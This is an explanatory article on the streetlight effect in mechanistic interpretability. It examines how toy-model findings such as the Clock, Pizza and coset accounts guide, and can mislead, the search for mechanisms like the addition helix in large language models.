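# The streetlight effect in interpretability research guided by toy-model results

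## How a result in a toy model can steer research on large models

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that examines the computations inside neural networks to learn how they produce their outputs. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have billions of parameters, and nobody can tell what a network is doing just by reading them. Researchers therefore often start with a toy model, a small network that they train on a simple task or build by hand so that they can understand all of it. They work out a mechanism there, then look for the same mechanism in a large model.

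This order of work risks the streetlight effect, which means searching where it is easy to see rather than where the target is likely to be. The name comes from a joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. In interpretability, the worry is that researchers find a mechanism in large models, or believe they have found it, mainly because they learned what it looks like from a toy model.

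### Toy models, mechanisms and circuits

A toy model can be small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They could list and test every sub-network, which is infeasible in a language model. Toy models can also supply ground truth, because someone who builds a network by hand knows which algorithm it runs and can check whether an interpretability method recovers it.

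Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Attention heads move information between positions, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single position and often supply stored facts. The residual stream at any layer equals the initial vector plus everything the components have added to it so far, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers can therefore split a computation into the contributions of single components.

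A mechanism is the sequence of internal computations by which a network produces a behaviour. A circuit is the subset of components and connections that researchers think produces the behaviour. Finding a circuit shows where in the network the computation happens. To explain what happens there, researchers propose a candidate algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that the network may be carrying out.

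Méloux and colleagues distinguish "where-then-what" research, which isolates a circuit and then interprets it, from "what-then-where" research, which starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the network for a place where it fits. They observe that no systematic method exists for choosing the candidates, and that researchers have proposed a few by hand. Researchers can get a candidate from a toy precedent, which is an earlier toy-model result describing a mechanism that they then look for in a large model.

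### How researchers test a proposed circuit

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another input to see how the output changes. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations. She then runs it on "The capital of Italy is", but at one layer she replaces the residual stream vector at "Italy" with the stored vector from "France". If the model now outputs "Paris", that vector carried the identity of the country and later layers used it. If the model still outputs "Rome", the later layers got the country from somewhere else, perhaps because an attention head had already copied it further along the sentence. Repeating the swap at every layer and position maps where the information travels.

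The effect is usually a matter of degree, so researchers measure it using the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. Suppose "Rome" leads "Paris" by 4 points on the Italy prompt and trails it by 4 on the France prompt. If a patch on the Italy prompt puts "Paris" 2 points ahead, it has moved the difference by 6 of the 8 points, recovering 75% of the effect. This locates the information about the country but doesn't show how the model gets from a country to its capital, since quite different procedures could produce the same 75%.

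Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by replacing it with its average over many inputs. If the model stops naming capitals when a researcher ablates a certain head, the behaviour depended on that head. If the model still names them, that is weaker evidence that the head normally plays no part, because large models often have redundant pathways and can perform nearly as well without a component they normally use.

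Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when the researcher ablates everything outside a proposed circuit. If the right capital leads by 5 points in the full model and by 4 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 80%. Barez and colleagues call this share sufficiency, and note that researchers often count a circuit as faithful only if removing it also damages the behaviour. By their estimate, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour, which leaves enough unexplained for a second mechanism to go unnoticed.

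### Three points at which a toy precedent can act

A toy result first influences what researchers look for in large models. *Streetlight Effects* (Khurana, 2023) treats the effect as a bias in what scientists choose to study. A toy precedent makes one mechanism much easier to study than its alternatives by supplying a description, a list of expected traces and often working code. Researchers have no such test ready for a mechanism that nobody has described.

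An experiment in *A hypothesis is a liability* (2020) illustrates how a fixed hypothesis can narrow attention. Students received invented data on the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people. A plot of the two variables showed a gorilla. One group had to test three specific hypotheses, while the other only had to say what it concluded from the data. *The data-hypothesis conversation*, a follow-up by the same authors, reports that students without hypotheses were almost five times as likely to notice the gorilla. *The data-hypothesis relationship*, a response by critics, objects that finding an irrelevant gorilla hardly resembles a scientific insight. The objection is fair, since the experiment shows that people overlook things but not how much this hinders a science.

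Genetics offers a better measure of the harm, in a case close to that of toy models because it involves mice. Some human genes have counterparts in laboratory mice, which makes them cheaper to study, so researchers collect data on them first. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to separate the effect of early data from the merits of the genes. Diseases with early evidence of a promising genetic target were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases where early efforts had failed. In the paper's laboratory experiment, revealing the value of an attractive but inferior project also reduced discoveries, because participants relied on one another's results and explored less. Competition weakened the effect but did not remove it. We can infer little about the size of the effect in interpretability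 from its size in genetics, but the finding shows that an early success can be worse for a field than an early failure.

A toy-model result can also lower the standard of evidence for claiming that a large model uses the same mechanism. A researcher who knows the complete mechanism from the toy model may find two signs of it in the large model and assume the rest is there. If her measurements don't match the proposed algorithm, she can adjust the algorithm until it fits. This is post-hoc fitting unless she then tests the adjusted version on new measurements that could refute it.

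Finally, selective publication can make a familiar mechanism seem more common than it is. Barez and colleagues list cherry-picking among the field's problems, noting that papers often report selected examples, or capabilities on which a method does well, and may leave out negative results and failures. Suppose ten teams look for a familiar mechanism in ten models that all lack it, using a test that gives a false positive 10% of the time. On average, one team will wrongly conclude that its model has the mechanism. If only that team publishes, readers see one confirmation and no failures, even if the team was careful.

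A toy result can influence what a team studies, what evidence it accepts, or both. A team may pick its subject because of a toy result and still test it rigorously, or choose its subject well but accept weak evidence because of the toy result.

### Casper's critique and the defence of toy models

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, raised this worry in a 2023 critique of mechanistic interpretability. He reviewed some of the field's best-known studies, which covered curve detection in image networks, induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated sequences), indirect object identification, and modular addition. He noted that none of them explained the choice of task. He suspected that some results were in effect "p-hacked", meaning researchers could have tried several tasks and written up the one that came out well.

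Casper also objects that in all these cases a person could easily write down how the task might work, which made it trivial to generate a mechanistic hypothesis. People use neural networks for problems whose solutions they cannot write down. If proposing the hypothesis is the hard part, as he holds, then success on these tasks is weak evidence of success on harder ones.

Casper's example is the study of indirect objects in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The model is not a toy, but the task was narrow. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives milk to someone, the model answers "Mary". The proposed procedure was to collect the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one left. Casper tried a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and then Bob gives roller skates to someone. The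 procedure yields "Alice", but GPT-2 small correctly answers "Charlie". So the procedure describes the model on a restricted set of sentences and doesn't explain the rest of its ability.

A 2025 review of open problems in mechanistic interpretability by Lee Sharkey and colleagues includes a paragraph on this worry, headed "Streetlight Interpretability". Defenders of the field share part of the concern. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a reply to sceptics, calls for analysing problems that really matter and not only toy problems that illustrate a method.

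Casper endorses exploratory work, including work on toy models, but objects to its taking the largest share of the effort. A reader replied that solving toy problems has often led scientists to theories of real ones. Casper agreed, but answered that toy problems may be a more tractable kind of problem than real ones, and that work on them should at some point lead to competitive engineering.

The defence seems right that toy models supply useful hypotheses. A researcher with no idea what a large model's hundreds of attention heads might compute has little to test, and a toy result at least gives her a claim that could turn out to be false. Toy models also expose faults in the tools. Méloux and colleagues showed how many wrong explanations pass the usual tests, which required a network small enough to search exhaustively.

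### What a confirmation is worth

How much a successful test should raise belief in a mechanism depends on how often a wrong explanation would pass the same test. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a large model uses the mechanism from the toy model or some rival, so that the prior odds are one to one. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a pass are

prior odds × (chance of a pass if the mechanism is right ÷ chance of a pass if the rival is right).

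If the right mechanism passes a test 90% of the time and the rival passes 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and a pass raises belief in the right mechanism from 50% to 60%. If the rival passes only 10% of the time, the ratio is 9 and belief rises to 90%. A researcher would need six independent passes of the weaker test to do better than one pass of the stronger. The calculation requires an estimate of how often the rival passes, but a researcher who took her only candidate from a toy model may have no rival in mind.

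Rival explanations of a network can very often pass the same test. In what-then-where research, which starts from a candidate algorithm, a common test changes an intermediate value in the algorithm, makes the matching swap inside the network, and counts how often the two outputs agree. Méloux and colleagues tried two different algorithms on their XOR network, and both passed perfectly, with 159 different fits between them. When they started from circuits instead, they found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR without error, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of perfect fits in the what-then-where search from 8 to 3,700. They concede that such networks differ drastically from language models, but anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why it would.

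The test relies on a map that matches states of the network to variables of the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a map of unlimited complexity can fit any network to any algorithm. In the paper's experiments, such maps scored 100% on the indirect-object task in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. A test that everything passes has a likelihood ratio of 1, so passing it leaves a 50% belief at 50%. Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this result but requires an assumption about how networks store information.

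A toy-model result can legitimately affect the prior odds. If it justifies starting at three to one rather than even odds, a pass on the weaker test brings belief to 82% instead of 60%. Whether it justifies those odds depends on how well findings carry over from one network to another.

### What has to correspond between two models

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes five ways a mechanism in one model may correspond to a mechanism in another. The components may perform the same function, appear at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space. Trott regards shared function as the minimum. The other correspondences strengthen the case that two circuits are the same.

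Trott then tested timing and position on a simple component, heads that attend to the preceding token, in four sizes of the open Pythia models with nine training runs each. The heads appeared at about the same time in all the models, after roughly 1,000 training steps or two billion tokens, but the layer they appeared in varied much more. The study measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, and the models shared their training data and basic design. This is close to the easiest case for generalisation, and even here timing was much more consistent than position.

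Large models can have enough in common for some findings to transfer between them. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred directions in the residual stream, including one that governs refusals, across 110 pairs of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They fitted a linear map between the two residual streams on unlabelled prompts, and how much transferred depended on which prompts they used. Such a map needs inputs that both models can process. A language model and a toy network trained only on pairs of numbers share very few, so evidence that a mechanism from the toy network also exists in the language model has to come from tests on the language model itself.

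## Rival explanations of toy networks that learn modular addition and permutations

A researcher who takes a candidate algorithm from a toy model trusts that someone explained the toy model correctly. Some of the most complete explanations of neural networks are of networks trained on two simple tasks, modular addition and the multiplication of permutations. For both tasks, later researchers examined very similar or identical networks and explained them differently, even though the networks were small enough to test on every possible input.

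### The Clock algorithm

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, so 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised its training pairs but did badly on the others. It got nearly all of the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, which suggests it had by then learned a general method.

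The method they found turns numbers into angles. The network represents a number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, a representation that researchers call a Fourier feature. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how far round the circle a step of 1 goes. The network then combines the two inputs as in the standard identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

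which give the cosine and sine of the summed angle. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)). The score is highest when c is the correct sum, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each unit is 30 degrees. To add 8 and 6, the algorithm adds 240 and 180 degrees and gets 420, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 units. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3, each 30 degrees away, get 0.87.

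Modulo 113, one circle separates the answers poorly. The correct answer scores 1, but with k = 1, answers off by 1 would score 0.998. With k = 52, they score −0.97, but an answer off by 50 scores 0.998. The trained network adds the scores from five values of k, called frequencies, and only the correct answer scores 1 on all five.

Nanda and colleagues called this procedure Fourier multiplication, and most researchers now call it the Clock algorithm. Their evidence was unusually thorough. Terms of the predicted form explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and they could read the trigonometric identities off the neurons. Ablating the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, whereas ablating all the others slightly improved it.

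### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether similar networks always find the same solution. They trained one transformer with ordinary attention and another with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. Both learned to add modulo 59 and placed the numbers on circles. The network with ordinary attention appeared to use the Clock algorithm. The one with constant attention did not, and the team worked out a different procedure for it, which they named the Pizza algorithm.

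The Pizza algorithm also starts by placing the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On the 12-hour clock, 8 and 6 lie at 240 and 180 degrees, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 210 degrees. The midpoint of 0 and 2 lies directly opposite, at 30 degrees. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and the midpoint of every other pair that does so falls on the same line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer, since twice 30 is 60 degrees, the position of 2, and twice 210 is 420, which is also 60.

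The resulting score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

This score is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 8 and 6, that distance is 0.87. For 1 and 7, which sit on opposite sides of the clock, the midpoint is the centre, so the distance is zero. The distance is also zero for 2 and 8, so the algorithm cannot distinguish this pair from 1 and 7, although their sums are 10 and 8.

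An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite pairs, but nearly opposite pairs still get low scores and are easy to misclassify. Using several circles compensates for this, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. Zhong and colleagues found that the network's accuracy fell from 100% with all six circles to 32.8% with only one.

The Clock procedure multiplies values that depend on different inputs, which attention makes possible. The Pizza procedure needs only sums and absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and so roughly doubles the angle. A layer of ordinary neurons can easily compute absolute values, which may be why the network without adjustable attention learned this solution.

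### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues separated the algorithms in three ways. In one, they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network and compared the network's scores with each formula. The Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the scores, and the Pizza formula about 99%.

Their next test, gradient symmetricity, measures whether a small change to the representation of a affects an output score in the same way as a small change to that of b. The two effects are the same in the Pizza algorithm, because the score depends only on the sum of the two representations, but they generally differ in the Clock, where the effect of changing one input depends on the value of the other. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% in the constant-attention network and 33.36% in the ordinary one.

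A third measure, distance irrelevance, is the variation in the correct answer's score among input pairs that are equally far apart, divided by its variation over all pairs. A low value means the distance between the inputs largely determines the score, as the Pizza's extra factor implies. Distance irrelevance was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

Someone who considered only the Clock could easily have mistaken the constant-attention network for another example of it. The network adds correctly, its representations form circles, and a 75% fit is within the 60 to 80% that Barez and colleagues consider typical for a circuit. But a good fit is weak evidence for the Clock. If a network followed the Pizza formula exactly on one circle, the Clock formula, suitably scaled, would still explain 8/π², or 81%, of the variance in its scores. Circular representations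 are also weak evidence, in a toy network or a language model, because both algorithms begin with them.

The team varied how much of the ordinary attention a network kept and found a sharp transition from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher level of attention. Some networks may mix the two, using the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

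This comparison covered only networks whose representations formed almost perfect circles. Zhong and colleagues reported that 34% of the one-layer transformers met this condition, as did 6 to 12% of those with two, three or four layers. In the others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and they left a detailed analysis of these networks for later. So even a study that found a rival to the best-known algorithm concentrated on the minority of networks that resembled the known case.

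### Two accounts of networks that multiply permutations

A permutation of five items is a way of ordering them, and there are 120. Multiplying two permutations means applying one and then the other, and the order matters. Two teams trained the same kind of network, with one hidden layer, to multiply these permutations, and they disagreed about what the network computes.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained it with representation theory, the branch of mathematics that describes rearrangements and symmetries as matrices. A representation ρ assigns each permutation a matrix, so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. On this account, the network

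1. looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for its two inputs;
2. multiplies them in its hidden layer to get ρ(ab);
3. scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c.

If c is correct, the final product is the matrix that changes nothing, which has the largest possible trace.

Modular addition fits the same scheme. Its matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the Clock's score, so the Clock is a special case of a general algorithm. The team also followed Nanda and colleagues' approach to gathering evidence, so earlier work on one toy model was already guiding the interpretation of another.

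The evidence was strong by the usual standards. The network produces 120 scores for every pair of inputs, and two patterns from the theory explained 84.8% of their variance. Keeping only those two patterns reduced the network's loss by 70%. The tables that encode the permutations could have used 120 dimensions but used 17, the number of entries in the two matrices involved (one four by four, the other a single number). Ablating the parts that were important according to the theory destroyed performance, while ablating the rest did no harm.

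Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated this set-up and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation relies on subgroups, which are sets of permutations closed under multiplication. For example, all permutations that leave item 5 in place form a subgroup. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset, such as the set of all permutations that move item 1 to place 5.

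A neuron could help determine whether a combined permutation belongs to that coset by adding two numbers. If the permutation applied first moves item 1 to place 3, the other must move whatever is in place 3 to place 5. One number therefore depends on where the first permutation moves item 1, and the other depends on which place the second permutation moves to place 5. In the paper's example, these numbers run from 4 to −4 in steps of 2 and cancel exactly when the two places match, so a nonzero total rules the coset out.

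A single neuron is an imperfect test for exact cancellation, because it also outputs zero for negative totals. Adding a second neuron with the signs reversed fixes this. The network can then identify the combined permutation from 25 such checks, one for each pairing of an item with a place, without having to multiply matrices.

The coset account also had extensive evidence. In 126 of 128 networks, removing every neuron that did not follow the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if the contributions must cancel. Replacing the neurons' usual activation function with an absolute value lowered the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account explains this improvement, because an absolute value is zero only when the contributions cancel, but the matrix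 account gives no reason to expect it.

Stander and colleagues also reexamined their predecessors' evidence. They proved that the number of cosets shared by the correct answer and a candidate answer can correlate with the trace in the matrix account. A network that only checks cosets could therefore produce the scores that had seemed to be evidence of matrix multiplication. The ablation results were also consistent with both accounts. Stander and colleagues could not find the lookup tables or the matrix products, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number that indicates whether a permutation is odd or even.

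Chughtai and colleagues had predicted the network's outputs, found matching structure in its weights and confirmed it with ablations, which is more evidence than most studies of large models provide. But the outputs and ablation results would have been much the same if the coset account were true, so they did little to favour either account.

### Explanations as proofs of accuracy

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, set a harder test. They reasoned that anyone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is without running it on every input. Their method uses the explanation to build an idealised network, then calculates how far the correct answer's score leads the others in that network. It also calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.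 The real network must be right on every input where the lead is larger than that limit, so the share of such inputs is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

An explanation that misses something important leaves a large gap between the real and idealised networks, and the guaranteed accuracy can fall to 0%, which is vacuous because no network can score lower. Checking every input would give the exact accuracy, but it takes longer and requires no understanding of the network.

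Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five items and could not get a useful bound from either the coset account or the matrix account. The coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network because it allows many choices of values that cancel in the right places, and some of those choices would make a poor network. The matrix account did not explain how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

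Their own explanation combines the two. Each neuron does use entries from the matrices of representation theory, but only in particular combinations. The matrices act on a small set of vectors, and each permutation only rearranges those vectors. For the most important matrices in this task, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The value a neuron gets from an input depends only on where one of these vectors ends up, so it is constant on cosets.

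The combined account also explained why networks learn one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size, as Chughtai and colleagues had found earlier. The more common family needs a set of only five vectors, while the other needs ten. A complete circuit has a neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, so it takes at least 25 neurons for the more common family and 100 for the other.

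With this explanation, the guaranteed accuracy was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest, and the calculation ran about three times as fast as checking every input. Many of the networks at 0% departed from the explanation in identifiable ways, such as lacking some of the expected neurons. The failed proofs had exposed networks that the team did not yet understand. All 100 networks showed the patterns that the two earlier teams had reported, so those patterns alone could not have revealed the problem.

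Wu and colleagues then repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true. The results went in the same direction as Stander's, so Stander's results are only weak evidence for the coset account, although results that contradicted its predictions would still have been strong evidence against it.

Proofs have the opposite weakness. A tight bound strongly supports an explanation, but a vacuous one does not refute it, because the researchers may have been too pessimistic when they translated a partly correct explanation into mathematics. Wu and colleagues concede that this may have happened with the coset account.

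### Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm

Two papers from 2025 argue that the differences between modular addition networks are smaller than they seemed. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) liken the networks' computation to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem guarantees that remainders identify a single number below the modulus if the divisors share no factor greater than 1 and their product is the modulus. For example, with a modulus of 91, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

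In the networks, each frequency favours a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and the correct sum is the one that all the frequencies favour. The match with the theorem is only approximate, because a prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues call the favoured groups approximate cosets, which also links their account to the work on permutations.

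The account predicts that the number of frequencies need only grow with the logarithm of the modulus. The team confirmed this growth in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention. It did not hold for networks with one hidden layer and no learned representation of their inputs, where the number of frequencies is about half the modulus.

McCracken and colleagues define an algorithm as the strategy of the whole network. They accept that quite different circuits, including the Clock and the Pizza, can do the computation at each frequency. The networks share an algorithm under this definition, but that algorithm does not specify how a network adds two angles, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ.

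Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a stronger claim about the circuits. They downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza, and examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention. For the frequency they examined in each network, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a filled disc, which is the pattern that midpoints produce. The Clock should have produced a circle, because it has already added the angles by this stage.

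They also proved that the Clock's circle cannot arise there if the neurons meet certain conditions. Hundreds of trained networks appeared to meet them, and they conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. If so, the Clock, the best-known algorithm in this literature, is an inaccurate description of an important step in the networks that made it famous.

Networks with constant and ordinary attention have nearly the same first-layer geometry, but their detailed computations still differ in degree. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity using every combination of inputs and answers, the values for the two kinds of network overlapped, but the difference was still very strong by the paper's statistics. Some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also contain a term that depends directly on the sum a + b, which suggests that attention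 does a little of the multiplication that the Clock requires.

The paper's broadest hypothesis is that all these networks approximate the same map from a pair of angles to the angle of their sum, through different intermediate steps. This is plausible but close to a restatement of the task. Almost any network that starts by representing numbers as points on circles and adds them correctly must compute something like that map, so we learn little about the mechanism from finding that the networks share it.

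Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Equivalence under this definition depends on a chosen level of abstraction, and they argue that a definition without one leads to absurd results.

They turned this idea into a measure of similarity and tested it on transformers they had built by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. Two algorithms can therefore differ in their details and still belong to the same family.

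By this definition, the Clock and Pizza formulas are different explanations, since one fits the constant-attention network much better than the other does. The remainder strategy is a third, more abstract explanation, which both kinds of network implement. Anyone who reports the Clock in a larger model therefore has to say which level of explanation they mean. Evidence that the model combines several frequencies would support the shared strategy, but a claim about the Clock itself also needs a test that a Pizza network would fail.

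## Addition in large language models: the Clock algorithm or a collection of heuristics

Several teams have found that large language models that can add place numbers on circles, although ordinary addition does not wrap around and so does not obviously require this. One team concluded that the models use the Clock algorithm, the angle-adding method known from toy networks. Another team examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and concluded that they use a large collection of rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm.

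### Fourier features in a fine-tuned model

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.74% of unseen questions correctly. They then used a technique called the logit lens to convert each layer's output into scores for the possible answers.

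Some layers gave higher scores to all numbers close to the right answer, which the team calls approximation. Others gave higher scores to all numbers that leave the same remainder as the answer when divided by a given number, such as all even numbers when the answer is even, which the team calls classification. The scores formed waves along the number line, and the strongest short waves repeated about every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers. For 15 + 93, long waves narrow the answer down to somewhere near 108, and short waves pick out the even numbers and those ending in 8.

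To test whether the model needs these waves, the team filtered them out. Without the long waves in the MLPs, accuracy fell to 36%, and the model typically missed by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without the short waves in the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78%, and the errors were smaller than 6. Removing short waves from the MLPs or long waves from attention did almost no harm. This is good evidence that the model uses Fourier features, because the kind of error changed as predicted. The experiment doesn't show how the model combines the two numbers.

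Fine-tuning may have made the features more prominent. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning sharpened Fourier features that already existed in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Zhou and colleagues did find waves with similar periods in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 without fine-tuning, and 93% of GPT-J's errors were multiples of 10. But a model that relied on separate rules for the last digit would also make such errors.

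GPT-2-XL trained from scratch only on addition reached 94% accuracy without any Fourier features, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% from scratch, but it reached 100% in all five runs when given the pre-trained model's number embeddings (the initial vectors for number tokens), which do contain Fourier features. So researchers studying a toy model trained on ordinary addition might never have thought to look for circles.

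*Convergent Evolution* (2026) traces the difference to how a model splits numbers into tokens. If the answer spans several tokens, the model has to compute each one modulo 1,000, which forces it to learn circles. If the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the optimizer (the training procedure that updates the weights) affects which representation the model learns.

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2024) studied a toy model of ordinary addition and found a different mechanism from the Clock algorithm. The model, a one-layer transformer trained on multi-digit addition, handles the digits in parallel streams, with different procedures for different positions. A team that started from this toy model would have had reason to look for digit streams in GPT-J instead of rotating angles.

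### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) starts from the Clock algorithm. It studies GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, without fine-tuning, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of these sums right, respectively. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J, whose MLPs are simpler than Llama's.

They propose that the residual stream represents a number a through nine quantities: a itself, and

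cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line combined with a circle traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" calls the whole structure a generalised helix. The number 37 is seven tenths of the way round the circle of period 10 and two fifths of the way round the circle of period 5. The number 47 is at the same points as 37 on those circles and on the circle of period 2, but it is further along the line and further round the circle of period 100.

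The team analysed GPT-J's number representations and found that periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out, though period 2 did so with 360 numbers but not with 361. They also included period 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10. The choice of periods was somewhat loose, so the case for the helix depends on the tests that followed.

The main test was a variant of activation patching. The team ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with the helix's approximation of the vector for the right number. If the helix leaves out information the model needs, the right answer's score should barely rise. They compared the helix with the real vector, with circles alone, with a polynomial, and with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most and requires no assumptions about numbers. The table gives the rise in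 the right answer's score at the layer where each version did best.

| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
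| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

On addition, the helix recovered 86% of the real vector's effect and PCA recovered about 74%, but the helix did worse than PCA on the last three tasks. The equation is the most informative of these three because its answer is a itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that GPT-J may store information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture, but they are confident that it uses the helix to add.

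Their controls support this. When they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%, it still beat PCA. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no meaningful effect on the answer, so the nine quantities are not flexible enough to fit an arbitrary arrangement. Ablating the helix's directions hurt addition about as much as ablating the entire vector. These results are strong evidence about how GPT-J stores numbers, but they don't show that it adds with the Clock algorithm, since the Pizza algorithm also starts with circles.

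### The step from two helices to one

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds in four steps:

1. It represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

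Patching supports this division of labour. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for a + b approximated the last token's vector better than 27-dimensional PCA. The outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 fitted the helix for the sum increasingly well and influenced the answer mostly through later layers. From layer 19 on, more of the MLPs' influence was direct.

The team also studied individual neurons and found that GPT-J could still solve 80% of the prompts with only 1% of its neurons (4,587) intact. They modelled the input to each of these neurons as a sum of waves in a, b and a + b, using the same four periods, plus linear terms. When they replaced the real inputs with the modelled ones, GPT-J kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real ones. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 responded mainly to a and b separately, while those in later layers responded mainly to a + b.

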